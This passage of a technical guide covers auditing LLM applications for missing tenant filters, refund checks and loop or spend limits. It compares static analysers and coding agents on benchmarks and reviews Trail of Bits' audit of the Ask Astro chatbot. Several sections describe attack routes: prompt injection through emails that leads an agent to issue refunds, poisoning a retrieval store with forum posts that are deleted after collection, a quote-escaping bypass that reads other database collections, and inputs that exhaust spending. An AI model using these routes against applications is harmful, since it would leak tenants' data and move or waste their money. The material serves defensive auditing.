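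An auditor can't assume that a spending setting still works as it once did. Willison (2024) welcomed a new OpenAI project budget because, according to its settings page, requests over the limit would be rejected. A later forum thread, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes OpenAI documentation saying that going over the budget only triggered alerts and requests continued. OpenAI now offers both limits that block requests and budgets that only trigger alerts. The auditor can test which one is in place by setting a limit of a few dollars on a test project and checking whether requests fail once spending passes it.

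## How does an auditor find a check that is not there?

An auditor can list the operations in the code that need a check and work out whether the right check comes before each one. A text search can find `while True` or `ADMIN_DATABASE_URL`, but not a tenant condition that nobody wrote. *SPLASH* (2026) notes that static analysers often have no pattern to match either.

### Listing entry points and sinks

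An *entry point* is any place where a request or outside data starts the application's code. Besides the obvious web routes, entry points include queue workers, scheduled jobs, incoming messages from other companies' servers, and the tools on an MCP server that the repository ships. Xygeni's *Broken Object Level Authorization (BOLA / IDOR)*, the documentation for a commercial scanner, treats an MCP tool like a web route. If the tool takes an argument such as `documentId`, the code has to verify that the caller owns that document.

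A *sink* is an operation that the auditor wants guarded. Text searches like these find most of them:

```sh
rg -n '\.(search|query|get|add|delete)\(|SELECT|DELETE' src/   # stored data
rg -n '"type": "function"|@tool|\.tool\(|TOOLS' src/           # tool registrations
rg -n 'Client\(|OpenAI\(|connect\(|requests\.' src/            # outgoing clients
rg -n 'responses\.create|\.invoke\(|Runner\.run' src/          # model calls
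```

Names vary between projects, so the auditor should also search the list of dependencies for libraries that contact a database, a model provider or another service, and open every file that imports one. Every paid model call needs a budget, and a call inside a cycle also needs a limit that covers the whole cycle.

The check can sometimes come after the read. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) treats a read as taking effect when the data leaves the endpoint, so a program may fetch a record, check its owner and then respond. In an LLM application, the check has to come earlier, before the text enters a prompt.

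### What counts as a check

Yang and colleagues built FLINT, a tool that looks for broken access control in web applications, and their definition of an adequate check also suits a person reading code. On every path to the sink, the check must act for the authenticated caller, concern the object that the sink touches, stop the request if it fails, and be strong enough for the operation. Each of the first four checks below breaks one of these conditions for a refund:

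```python
order = orders.get(order_id)

if order.tenant != body["tenant"]: raise PermissionError    # requester picks the tenant
if ticket.tenant != caller.tenant: raise PermissionError    # checks only the ticket
if order.tenant != caller.tenant: log.warning("mismatch")   # carries on regardless
if not caller.may("view", order): raise PermissionError     # too weak for a refund

if not caller.may("refund", order): raise PermissionError   # right
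```

The last line is right only if `may` compares the order's tenant with the caller's, so the auditor has to read that function too.

FLINT found 112 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 44 of 57 popular open-source applications, and the researchers confirmed each one with a working attack. In 40 cases there was no check, in 41 the program checked the wrong object, and in 12 the requester could choose whose rights counted. These proportions partly reflect what FLINT can detect, but they are a good reason not to pass a sink just because a permission check is nearby.

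### Tracing a value to its origin

The auditor works out where each value in a check comes from. FLINT distinguishes values that come from the caller's session, the request, a stored record or a constant. An LLM application adds model output as another source, which deserves no more trust than the request. To keep tenants apart, a check has to compare a value from the verified session with a value from the stored record.

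One of FLINT's findings looked like a textbook check. A popular business-intelligence platform let users delete their personal access tokens, and before each deletion the program called a standard permission library with the right action and type. The same mistake in a refund tool would look like this:

```python
# Describes the order as the caller's own, so it always passes: wrong
require(caller, "refund", {"id": order_id, "tenant": caller.tenant})

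# Reads the owner from the stored order: right
order = orders.get(order_id)
require(caller, "refund", {"id": order.id, "tenant": order.tenant})
```

The platform's code treated the caller as the token's owner instead of looking up the owner. Anyone who learned the identifier of another user's token could delete that token, even if the other user belonged to a different tenant. The language model the researchers used found no flaw in this code. When they asked it whether anything restricted the deletion, it cited the permission check.

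A value's origin can also change while its name stays the same. Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025) describes a flaw in Indico, an open-source tool for organising events. Simplified, the code was:

```python
def export_user(self, user):                  # the person who is logged in
    user = User.get(self._user_id)            # now the requested account
    if not user.can_be_modified(user):        # compares the account with itself
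        raise HTTPAPIError("You do not have access to that info", 403)
```

The check always passed, so any user could read anyone's account information.

The auditor also traces the source of each value in a budget check. The ceiling should come from configuration, the amount spent and the `run_id` from the server, and the tenant from the session.

### The worksheet

The auditor traces the calls from each sink back to the entry points. The sink passes only if every path to it includes the check. If a clerk's chat and a nightly job both reach `payments.refund`, each path needs its own row, because the check may be on only one of them.

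This is the worksheet for the original assistant:

| Sink | Required check | Origin of the value | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `store.search` | Condition on the caller's tenant | No tenant reaches the call | Fail | `search_documents` takes only `query`, and `store.search` adds no filter |
| `payments.refund` | Credential limited to the caller | `PAYMENT_KEY`, from the environment | Fail | One key covers both companies' orders |
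| `payments.refund` | Caller may refund this order and amount | Order and amount from model output | Fail | No comparison with a stored order |
| `FUNCTIONS[call.name]` | Tool is on a fixed list | Name from model output, list from source code | Pass | An unknown name raises `KeyError` |
| `llm.responses.create` | Limit on turns | No limit, and the exit depends on model output | Fail | `while True`, with nothing outside `answer` to stop it |
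| `llm.responses.create` | Budget reserved before the call | No budget | Fail | No budget code between login and the call |

On a real repository, the evidence should include the file, line and commit, so that someone else can repeat the reading.

Some rows need a third verdict, "open". In the repaired assistant, the credential row for `payments.refund` stays open until the auditor decodes an issued token, because the authorisation server's policy is in another system. FLINT has a similar middle verdict for accesses that depend on a check it can neither confirm nor refute.

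A pass needs stronger evidence than a fail, because an auditor stops looking after a mistaken pass, whereas a mistaken fail only wastes the time someone spends testing it. FLINT applies this rule by letting its language model flag any access as unguarded, but clearing an access only if separate, deterministic code has verified a check on it. An auditor who uses a coding agent can follow the same rule by asking the agent for the line number of each check and reading that line.

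The auditor also has to redo the worksheet after a repair, because repairs add sinks. The repaired refund tool fetches an order and a ticket, and each fetch needs its own tenant condition.

### Rules that match an absence

Semgrep is a static analysis tool whose rules resemble the code they match. A rule can express an absence by matching every call to a sink and excluding the guarded form:

```yaml
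rules:
  - id: search-without-tenant
    languages: [python]
    severity: WARNING
    message: This search has no tenant condition
    patterns:
      - pattern: store.search(...)
      - pattern-not: 'store.search(..., where={..., "tenant": $T, ...}, ...)'
```

The three dots stand for any code, and `$T` for any value. The rule gives these results:

```python
store.search(query, top_k=5)                             # reported, correctly
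store.search(query, where={"tenant": caller.tenant})     # not reported, correctly

store.search(query, where={"tenant": body["tenant"]})    # not reported: a miss

store = TenantStore(raw_store, caller.tenant)
store.search(query, top_k=5)                             # reported: a false alarm
```

The rule raises a false alarm because it examines only this call, and the wrapper adds the tenant inside another class. A project that uses the wrapper everywhere is better off with a rule that reports any import of the underlying store outside the wrapper's file.

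The pattern misses `body["tenant"]` because `$T` accepts any value. Replacing `$T` with `caller.tenant` would catch it, but would also report correct code that calls the same value `session.tenant`. The new pattern would still accept a `caller` object that the program had built from the request.

A rule needs a different kind of exclusion when the check is a separate statement from the call it protects. Semgrep's *My rule with pattern-not doesn't work* gives the example of a call to `make_transaction` that is acceptable only after `verify_transaction`. `pattern-not` fails here because it removes a match only if the excluded code is the same size, and the match is one call while the exclusion covers two. `pattern-not-inside` works because it removes any match that lies within the excluded code. But it doesn't show that a failed verification stops the transaction.

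A rule can also look for a missing check on a whole class. Semgrep's public registry includes a C# rule, *csharp.dotnet.security.audit.missing-or-broken-authorization.missing-or-broken-authorization*, that matches every controller (a class that handles web requests) except those marked `[Authorize]` or `[AllowAnonymous]`. Excluding `[AllowAnonymous]` makes sense because the developer has explicitly chosen to allow access without a login. But `[Authorize]` on its own requires only a login, so a controller can satisfy the rule and still give Acme's clerks Birch's records.

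### Following a value through the program

CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis engine, can follow a value from one function to another. According to GitHub's *Creating path queries*, a path query needs a source (where the value starts), a sink (where it must not arrive unchecked), and the steps that link them. A query with the request body as its source and the tenant in a search filter as its sink could find the case that the Semgrep rule missed, even if the value passed through several functions. For refunds, the source would be `call.arguments` and the sink would be the order number in `payments.refund`.

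The query also has to recognise the checks that make a value safe. GitHub's *CodeQL now supports sanitizers and validators in models-as-data* (2026) announced that, since version 2.25.2, a project can declare its own checks in a YAML file. A *barrier* is a function whose output CodeQL treats as safe. A *barrier guard* is a function that returns true or false, and CodeQL stops following the value on the branch where the check has succeeded. If the auditor declares the refund check as a guard, the query reports only the paths that skip it. However, CodeQL does not verify that the declared function is the right check. If the function checks only whether the caller may view the order, the query will miss every unsafe refund that passes that check.

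A path query for untrusted tenant values wouldn't report the assistant's own search, because no tenant value reaches it. The auditor needs a query that reports every search that `caller.tenant` does not reach. GitHub's *CodeQL library for C#* lists similar predicates for authorisation. `needsAuth` matches methods that may need a check, `hasAuthViaCode` and `hasAuthViaAttribute` match methods that have one, and `missingAuth` matches methods that should have one but don't.

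If CodeQL fails to follow a value all the way through the code, a path query misses a flaw, while a negative query raises a false alarm.

Frameworks often cause such gaps because they call functions indirectly. In the assistant, no line calls `issue_refund` by name. The expression `FUNCTIONS[call.name]` selects it at run time, so an analyser may miss the connection between the model's output and the refund. An auditor working by hand can link the loop to every function in the registry. IAL-Scan, the loop scanner from Hou and colleagues, does something similar for the frameworks it models.

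Frameworks can also hide a check that exists. In an example from Semgrep, a class called `AdminDashboard` returns project data with no visible check, but its parent class makes the framework run `login_required` and `admin_required` before every method. GitHub's *Insecure Direct Object Reference* describes a CodeQL query that flags C# methods accepting a record's identifier without checking the caller's right to the record. In *False positive*, alensiljak (2024) reported dozens of probable false alarms from this query and a related one, in a project that checked permissions through a custom attribute. The reply was that general rules could hardly recognise such an attribute, and that alensiljak would probably have to dismiss the alerts.

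Before recording a fail, the auditor should read the function's decorators, its parent classes, the place where the application registers the route, and any middleware that runs first. The auditor also has to read the code of any checks found there. Semgrep found an application that ran `validate_project_access` before every request to a group of routes, but the function contained only a note to implement it in the next version.

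If the path is still unclear, the auditor can set a breakpoint at the sink to see the actual chain of calls for one request, including the framework's calls. This doesn't show paths that the request didn't take.

### Inferring the rule from the rest of the code

If 19 of 20 searches have a tenant filter, the twentieth is the one to inspect, even if there is no written rule about filters. Engler, Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a general method in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001) and used it to find hundreds of bugs in systems such as Linux and OpenBSD.

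They infer what programmers believed from what the code does. Some beliefs are certain. Code that follows a pointer must assume the pointer isn't null, so if a later line tests whether it is null, either the test is pointless or the earlier line is a bug. Other beliefs are only possible. One filtered search might mean that all searches need a filter, or the filter might be specific to that search. For these, Engler and colleagues count how often the pattern holds. If e of n uses have the check, the score is

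z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p₀ is an expected share, usually 0.9. The higher the score, the sooner a person should read the exceptions.

| Searches with a filter | z |
|---|---|
| 999 of 1,000 | 10.4 |
| 190 of 200 | 2.4 |
| 19 of 20 | 0.7 |
| 4 of 5 | −0.7 |
| 0 of 20 | −13.4 |

The score ranks exceptions but doesn't prove that any of them is a bug. The twentieth search, for example, might cover only public help pages. An auditor can read every exception in a product with 20 searches, so the formula is more useful for large codebases.

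The last row of the table shows why the method fails when all 20 searches lack a filter. Nothing in the code supports the rule, so the 20 faulty searches end up at the bottom of the list. If a developer then repairs one search, the method can even infer the opposite rule, because 19 of 20 still have no filter and the repaired one looks like the mistake. An application that began with a single customer could easily have few or no filters, so an auditor should use this method to decide what to read first, and the worksheet to decide what passes.

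When the searches all agree, other evidence in the code can help. Engler and colleagues point out that a security check must protect something. If a repository contains a `TenantStore` class that nothing uses, or a `tenant_id` column that no query reads, somebody probably meant to separate the tenants. Acme and Birch's assistant has only one search, so there is no majority to compare it with. But its system prompt includes an instruction to use only one company's data, which contradicts a search that fetches both companies' documents.

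Chucky, a later tool by Yamaguchi, Wressnegger and colleagues (2013), compares a function only with others that use similar programming interfaces, and works well with 10 to 30 of them. It relies on missing checks being rare, which the researchers consider true of mature projects but not of all code. It also does not examine what the program does with a check's result, so it could treat code that only logs a tenant mismatch the same as code that stops the request.

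Tools that rely on a majority usually need about 80% of the cases to agree, which means at least four correct examples for each faulty one, according to Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Detecting Missed Security Operations Through Differential Checking of Object-based Similar Paths*. Their own tool, IPPO, needs only two similar paths through one function. An auditor can look for the same kind of mismatch:

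```python
if category:
    return store.search(query, where={"tenant": caller.tenant,
                                      "category": category})
return store.search(query)                   # same documents, no tenant
```

IPPO reported 754 cases in four large C programs, and Liu and colleagues confirmed by hand that 161 of them were new bugs. Only ten of the 161 were missing checks, and most of the rest were resource leaks, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would find missing authorisation.

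FLINT compares endpoints that handle the same type of object, and reports one if at least two others have a stronger check. It found a flaw this way in a plugin for Mattermost, a workplace chat application. The plugin checked that users owned a comment before letting them delete or edit it, but not before letting them restore a deleted one.

After finding one flaw, an auditor should read the rest of the file. Yang and colleagues ran FLINT on 227 endpoints that shared a file with a known vulnerability. FLINT put 37 of them in its highest-confidence group, and 24 of those had the same flaw.

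### Confirming a finding safely

An auditor may have overlooked a check that seems to be missing, so each finding needs a test. The safest place to run it is a separate copy of the application with invented data and two test tenants. Yang and colleagues confirmed their findings on local copies, using two accounts with the lowest privileges that the endpoint accepted. An administrator's account would be a poor choice because it may be allowed to see everything.

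To test the search, the auditor plants a document with a random marker in one tenant and looks for it from the other:

```python
text = f"Courier contract: 30 days' notice. Marker {uuid4()}"
store.add(text, tenant="birch-test")

assert text in found_by(birch_clerk, text)        # its owner can find it
assert text not in found_by(acme_clerk, text)     # fails if the search leaks
```

`found_by` logs in as the clerk and returns the passages that the application retrieved. The last line fails when the test runs against the original assistant, which confirms the finding. The line before it guards against a false pass. If the store hasn't finished indexing the document, nobody can find it, and the Acme clerk's empty result doesn't show that the tenants are isolated.

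The test searches for the planted text because a vaguer query might return five of Acme's own documents and hide the defect. It also checks the retrieved passages rather than the model's answer, because the model may omit the marker even when the search has leaked it.

Each path to the documents needs its own test. For an answer cache, the Birch clerk must ask a question before the Acme clerk asks the same one. For a fetch by identifier, the Acme clerk requests the Birch document by its identifier.

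To test the refund tool, the auditor can replace the payments service with an object that only records requests, and replace the model with a stand-in that outputs a refund call for a Birch order. If the object records a refund request when the stand-in runs in an Acme clerk's session, that confirms the finding. The auditor doesn't need a successful prompt injection, because the test checks whether the code would stop the call, whatever caused it.

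If only a hosted system is available, the auditor needs the owner's written permission, should use two tenants created for the test, and should stop as soon as the marker appears in the wrong tenant. Afterwards, somebody has to remove the marker from caches and conversation memory as well as from the store.

If the attack fails, the auditor should find the line that stopped it and add that line to the worksheet. Otherwise the auditor may pass other paths because of a check that covers only one. A test in which the attack succeeds is worth keeping, since it can later show that the repair works.

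### The Ask Astro audit

Ask Astro is an open-source support chatbot from the software company Astronomer, which also published it as a model for other developers of retrieval applications. In 2024 the security company Trail of Bits reviewed its code. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* begins with a map of two workflows, one that collects documents and one that answers questions. To answer a question, the application has a model write two alternative wordings, searches Weaviate, ranks the results with another company's service, removes irrelevant ones with a model, and then generates the answer. The auditors reported four problems:

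| Problem | Severity | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted posts stay in the store | High | No step removes a document after its source disappears |
| Data leak through Weaviate's Python client | Medium | Faulty escaping of quotation marks |
| Forged discussion threads | Low | A comment can imitate the template for a new thread |
| Excessive output when rewording a question | Low | A question can make the model write far more than two rewordings |

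The most serious problem in the Ask Astro chatbot was that it had no code to handle stored documents whose source had been deleted. An attacker could post false information on a forum just before Ask Astro collected its documents, and delete the post just afterwards. Moderators would see nothing, but the chatbot would keep using the text. A search for dangerous code couldn't have found this, because the existing code worked as intended. The auditors had to consider what should happen to a stored document when its source disappears, and then confirm that no code did it.

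The rewording problem concerns spending. Ask Astro limited the cost by using a cheap model for this step. But Trail of Bits warned that if the cheap and expensive models shared a key, an attacker could use up an account-wide limit and shut the chatbot down.

The severity of the data leak depended on what else the database held, which an auditor could not learn from the repository. Version 3 of Weaviate's client put a backslash before each quotation mark unless one was already there. If the input contained two backslashes and then a quotation mark, the first backslash escaped the second and the quotation mark ended the quoted text. An attacker could then make one query read from two collections. Ask Astro's own documents were public, so Trail of Bits described the impact as limited to installations where the same Weaviate database also held private documents, such as those of a company's internal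 chatbot. An auditor who read only the code would have to leave that row of the worksheet open until somebody listed the database's other contents.

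## How well do automated tools find these defects?

Trail of Bits found Ask Astro's worst problem by considering what the code should do. Automated tools can read far more code than a person, but most look for dangerous operations rather than missing checks.

Published tests measure a tool's *recall*, the share of real defects that it reports, and its *precision*, the share of its reports that are real defects. Defects that the tool misses stay in the product, and reviewers waste time on false reports. Both figures apply only to the kinds of defect in the test, so a scanner with 95% recall on exposed passwords may find no missing tenant filters.

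### Following data to a dangerous operation

Many scanners use *taint analysis*. Like a CodeQL path query, it follows untrusted values through the program and reports any that reach a dangerous operation unchecked. Scanners for LLM applications also treat model output as untrusted.

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents an open-source scanner with 57 rules for Python agents and their configuration files. The scanner treats a tool function's arguments and a model's replies as untrusted, and traces them to operations such as `eval()`, which runs text as code. It also checks for exposed keys, programs with administrator rights, and MCP servers that lack authentication or can reach too many files.

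On 22 samples with 42 labelled flaws, Agent Audit found 40 and raised six false alarms. Semgrep found 10 and Bandit, a common Python scanner, found 11, both without false alarms. Bandit's score isn't quite comparable because its published hits and misses add up to only 37 flaws. The samples contain 19 injection and code execution flaws, 9 in MCP and other components, and 14 involving data and authentication, most of them exposed credentials. General scanners have few rules for several of these types. Zhang and colleagues made both the tool and the benchmark, so the result mainly shows that Agent Audit's rules catch the flaws they were written for.

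Agent Audit also follows data only within one function. In the assistant, model output enters `answer` as `call.arguments` and reaches the payments service inside `issue_refund`, so the path crosses a function boundary. A planned demonstration of Agent Audit included finding unlimited iteration in a CrewAI project, but the published results don't measure this.

*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) presents a tool that follows model output across functions. It recognises 97 library functions that call a model, and uses a model to identify developers' wrappers around them. A static analyser then traces the replies from these calls to any of 236 dangerous operations, which run code, query databases, open files or contact other servers. Finally, a model discards paths on which the prompt is fixed text or the code already makes the value safe.

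TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known flaws. Two earlier tools found 17 and 7, but they couldn't analyse many of the cases. None of the 35 flaws was a missing permission check; 22 let an attacker run code, and the rest affected database queries (7), files (4) or network requests (2).

The researchers then scanned 4,772 GitHub repositories with at least 50 stars. Of the complete tool's 114 reports, 78 were correct. Without the final review by a model, 95 of 263 reports were correct. The review therefore removed 132 false alarms and 17 real flaws, although He and colleagues list only 4 flaws as lost. They submitted 40 issues to developers, who confirmed 7.

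### Why a data flow does not reveal a missing check

The assistant's refund tool shows why taint analysis doesn't suit this problem:

```python
# Original: model output reaches the refund
payments.refund(order_id, amount, PAYMENT_KEY)

# Repaired: model output still reaches the refund
order = orders.get(order_id, where={"tenant": caller.tenant})
if order is None or not caller.may("refund", order):
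    raise PermissionError("refund not permitted")
payments.refund(order.id, amount, payment_token(caller))
```

The agent is supposed to pass an order and an amount to this function, so the flow itself is not a defect. A rule that reports the flow will flag both versions, and a rule that permits it will flag neither. To distinguish them, the tool has to recognise that the code between the model and the refund compares the right order with the right caller. The same applies to the other two controls:

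| Defect | Data flow in the original | Data flow after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| No tenant filter | The question reaches the search | The same, plus the caller's tenant |
| No refund check | The order and amount reach the refund | The same, after a comparison |
| No limit on the loop | The conversation reaches the model | The same, a limited number of times |

Duarte and colleagues tested the ready-made rules of CodeQL and Semgrep on BAC-Bench, their benchmark of 30 published access-control flaws from 25 open-source web applications, including the LLM products Langflow, Flowise, Open WebUI and Khoj. Neither tool found any of the flaws. Semgrep produced 6,398 reports on the vulnerable versions, but only 66 concerned the right file or route, and none of those described the flaw.

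The model call also interrupts taint analysis. *Crossing the NL/PL Divide* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard tools don't treat a model's reply as untrusted, and that treating every reply as untrusted produces many false alarms. How much of an input reaches the reply depends on the prompt. Asking for a translation preserves a customer's message, asking for a score from 1 to 5 reduces it to a digit, and asking for Python code can turn it into a program.

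Xu and colleagues sorted 9,083 pairs of inputs and replies by how much of the input survived in the reply. They used the categories to predict whether untrusted text would pass through a model call, and scored 0.92 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and recall. This should help injection scanners raise fewer false alarms. It helps less with authorisation, because a reply of "yes" is too short to carry a database command but could still approve a refund.

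### Adding context to each operation

Cui (2026) argues in *Beyond Predefined Sinks* that a scanner needs to know more about an operation than its name. Suppose three tools can each run a system command. The first runs whatever command the model chooses, the second replaces the model's choice with a constant, and the third accepts only commands on a fixed list. A scanner that matches only the operation's name would report all three.

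For each sensitive operation, Cui's AgentSecGraph collects evidence about where the operation's values come from, whether they cross from an untrusted part of the program, what checks may guard it, what privileges it has, and what it affects outside the program. On 67 agent repositories, the tool processed 23,866 operations in 51 minutes on a laptop. It found evidence that an outside value may reach 41% of the operations, and it found a possible guard for 13%. For calls to external tools, which are closest to the assistant's refund, the shares were 11% and 1.4%.

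The tool recovered no privilege information for any of the 23,866 operations. An auditor would still have to trace the credential by hand to find out whose authority a tool call uses.

The analysis is mostly local and can miss a check elsewhere in the program, so some of the 87% of operations with no detected guard may still be protected. Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 didn't count as vulnerabilities because of protections or limits on use.

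In a separate test on nine cases, AgentSecGraph's output contained 91% of the relevant context, while the operation's name alone contained 20%. These percentages measure how complete the description is, not how many defects the tool detects. Such a tool could fill in part of an auditor's worksheet, but a person would still have to fill in the verdict column.

### Flaws with no missing line to match

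Rules written for a particular product can do better than general ones. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer and can control the files, browser and command line. They collected 446 published security advisories about it. They used the 229 that appeared before April 2026 to write ClawAudit, a set of 47 Semgrep rules and 30 CodeQL queries, and tested it on the 217 that appeared later.

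On those later advisories, ClawAudit raised Semgrep's recall from 22% to 67% and CodeQL's from 14% to 75%. The results by type of flaw cover all 446 advisories, including those behind the rules:

| Type of flaw | Advisories | Semgrep, before and after | CodeQL, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation bypass | 77 | 23% → 58% | 9% → 81% |
| Missing authorisation | 18 | 17% → 67% | 0% → 83% |
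| Resource exhaustion | 17 | 47% → 71% | 18% → 88% |
| Incomplete blocklist | 16 | 13% → 38% | 13% → 50% |

Many of the rules look for an operation with no matching guard in the same function. CodeQL did better on authorisation because its queries could recognise a call to a separate function that performs the check.

The scoring behind these recall figures is lenient. An advisory counted as found if the tool raised any warning in a file that the repair later changed, even if the warning was about something else. BAC-Bench is stricter and requires the report to describe the actual flaw.

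ClawAudit had low precision on the complete OpenClaw code. Its two versions produced 3,473 and 3,756 findings. The researchers inspected 25 from each and judged 3 from each (12%) correct, meaning only that the code matched the rule's pattern. The six correct findings came from narrow rules, such as one for authorisation functions that allow access by default. The broad rules that produced the most findings had no correct ones in the sample.

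Zhang and colleagues also explain which flaws resist such rules. If a repair adds a recognisable operation, a rule can look for code that lacks it. Other flaws have no such sign. Suppose an agent can fetch web pages but must not reach private networks:

```python
BLOCKED = ["10.0.0.0/8", "192.168.0.0/16"]                     # one range absent
BLOCKED = ["10.0.0.0/8", "172.16.0.0/12", "192.168.0.0/16"]    # all three
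```

Both lines are valid code with the same structure, so only someone who knows the private address ranges can tell that the first list is incomplete.

Ownership checks pose the same difficulty, because a function that opens any conversation by its identifier is correct if users share their conversations. A tool has to get the missing condition from another source, such as a written policy, an earlier fix or the behaviour of similar functions. Zhang and colleagues suggest inferring policies from permission functions, route definitions and earlier patches, then checking that every operation on a conversation or workspace first ties it to the current user.

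They excluded general denial of service because they consider it observable only when the program runs. That reason doesn't hold for agent loops, since IAL-Scan found missing loop limits by analysing source code. The resource exhaustion flaws they kept involve problems such as missing size checks and unlimited parsing, rather than repeated model calls.

A developer choosing a scanner can compare what each test actually contained:

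| Tool | Missing tenant or ownership condition | Missing authorisation | Missing step or spend limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | None described | MCP configuration only | Not measured |
| TaintP2X | No | No | No |
| AgentSecGraph | No detection test | No detection test | No detection test |
| ClawAudit | Ownership, in 10 advisories | Yes | Size limits, but not agent loops |
| ABSENTIA | Yes | Yes, in web routes | No |
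| IAL-Scan | No | No | Steps, but not money |

None of the tests included a missing spend limit, so a clean report from any of these tools is not evidence that an application has a spend limit.

### Coding agents in 2025

A language model can infer some of an application's unwritten rules from the names, data structures and neighbouring functions in its code. Early attempts to find access-control defects this way produced mostly false alarms.

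Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) tested two coding agents on 11 large open-source Python applications, using a simple prompt. One flaw the agents looked for was the *insecure direct object reference* (IDOR), which lets a user reach someone else's record by supplying its identifier. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, reported 59 IDORs, of which 13 were real. Codex, running o4-mini, reported 5, all false. In a later run with GPT-5-Codex, Codex reported 44, of which 2 were real. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced all three models with stronger ones.

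Ten of Claude Code's 13 correct reports came from one application, where it made no false reports. In the other ten applications, only 3 of its 49 reports were correct. The experiment couldn't measure recall, because nobody knew how many flaws the applications contained.

In a follow-up, Semgrep sorted Claude Code's reports by where the application kept its permission checks:

| Location of the check | Correct reports |
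|---|---|
| No check existed | 11 of 16 |
| In the same function or file | 3 of 6 |
| Spread across several files | 0 of 19 |
| In middleware or the framework | 0 of 18 |

(The correct reports add up to 14, one more than Semgrep's total.) The model did fairly well when the check was missing altogether. Most of its false alarms came from code whose check was elsewhere. In one case, a function fetched and returned a project with no visible check, but the function it called compared the project's owner with the logged-in user.

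*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) found that both model-based and traditional tools sometimes failed to follow the code far enough from one function to another, which was a major cause of the 5,896 false alarms in the study.

### Reviewing one route at a time

Two tests from 2026 suggest that giving a model a list of places to inspect greatly affects how well it finds flaws. In the first, Duarte and colleagues ran the open-weight model MiniMax-2.5 in two ways. One was as a plain agent that could explore each repository freely for up to 200 turns. It stopped after 59 turns on average, usually because it treated the work as finished, and found 3 of the 30 flaws in BAC-Bench.

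Their own system, ABSENTIA, found 19 with the same model. It first identifies the application's framework and has the model write search patterns for routes, user input, permission checks and database queries. Ordinary code then uses those patterns to map every route it can find. An agent reviews each route separately. It lists what the route should guarantee, finds the code that enforces each guarantee, and tries to describe a request that would break it.

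For the refund tool, a guarantee might be that clerks can refund only their own company's orders. A request that breaks it would come from an Acme clerk and contain a Birch order number. If the agent can describe such a request from the code it has read, it reports the route.

| Method | Flaws found | Reports per repository version | Precision, judged by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 3 of 30 | 6 | 74% |
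| One route at a time | 18 of 30 | 119 | 41% |
| One route at a time, with stated guarantees | 19 of 30 | 77 | 51% |

Reviewing routes separately accounts for nearly all the gain in recall. Stating the guarantees reduced the number of reports by a third but may not have improved precision. In a sample, a human reviewer confirmed 42% of the reports made with stated guarantees and 43% of those made without them.

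Of the 19 flaws ABSENTIA detected, it also reported 2 in the repaired code, so only 17 detections distinguished the flaw from its repair. A person has to read roughly two reports for each real one. The system gives most reports its highest confidence score, so they come in no useful order.

A stronger model reported slightly more flaws. The vulnerable route was on the map for 27 of the 30 flaws. MiniMax-2.5 reported 19 of those 27 and Claude Sonnet 5 reported 22, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Sonnet 5 also failed to find the three routes missing from the map. Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since overtaken both and could plausibly do better.

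BAC-Bench contains only flaws in web routes, so it does not measure how well the method would follow an agent's tool registry to a function such as `issue_refund`. An auditor could adapt the method by listing every tool alongside the routes and having the model review each one.

The second test supports the same conclusion, though Semgrep was evaluating its own product. Semgrep (2026) compared three systems in August on 275 manually reviewed code locations, some with an IDOR flaw and some without, from four repositories. Claude Security, using Anthropic's Mythos model, had 80% precision but only 14% recall. OpenAI's Codex Security had 11% recall. Semgrep's product, which uses data-flow rules to select code for a model to judge, had 58% precision and 60% recall. Anthropic has since released a newer version of Mythos, 5.2.

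Semgrep doesn't explain how it assembled its set of known flaws. If many came from its own product's findings, the comparison would favour that product, much as IAL-Scan's reference set favoured IAL-Scan.

In both tests, the less directed system missed most of the flaws, though its few reports were mostly correct. These results suggest that when a coding agent reviews an application and returns three accurate findings, many other flaws may remain.

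### Differences between repeated runs

The same model can give different results on the same code. In the 2025 experiment, three identical runs of Claude Code on one application produced 3, 6 and 11 findings, which only partly overlapped. Semgrep attributes this to the model losing details as it summarises a large codebase to fit its context window, but didn't test that explanation.

More directed systems seem more consistent between runs. Duarte and colleagues ran ABSENTIA five times on each of the eight flaws in their smallest applications. It found four flaws in every run, one in four runs, one in three runs, and two in none. Recall averaged 68% for a single run, and was 75% for all five runs combined and 50% when counting only the flaws found in every run. Results may vary more on larger applications, but the researchers ran those only once because of the cost. In Semgrep's August test,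 its product found 63 real flaws that Claude Security missed, and 40 of them appeared in all three of the product's runs.

Repeating a run can find some missed flaws, but two of the eight went undetected in all five runs. A run of ABSENTIA cost a median of $44 per repository version and up to $316, so several runs on a large application can cost more than $1,000.

Variation between runs also makes it unsafe to close a finding just because a later scan doesn't report it. In Duarte and colleagues' test, one flaw in the agent server Aegra was reported in each of the first three runs but in only one of the next two, although the code had not changed.

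## How severe is each finding?

A scanner's severity label often comes from the rule, not from the application. The Semgrep rule for missing tenant conditions labels every match `WARNING`, whether the search covers public help pages or two companies' contracts. To decide what the developers should repair first, an auditor needs facts about the application itself. For the original assistant, assuming that its documents include customers' emails, they are:

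| Fact | Search without a tenant filter | Refund without a check | Loop without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger it | Any clerk | Any clerk, or a stranger whose email the model reads | Any clerk, or a stranger whose email the model reads |
| Does it need prompt injection? | No | Only if a stranger triggers it | Not if a clerk triggers it |
| Who suffers the loss | Both tenants | Both tenants | Whoever pays for the model |
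| What it does | Reads documents | Moves money | Spends money |
| Can anyone undo it? | No | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Largest loss per request | Five passages per search, any number of searches | Every order that the key covers | No ceiling in the code |

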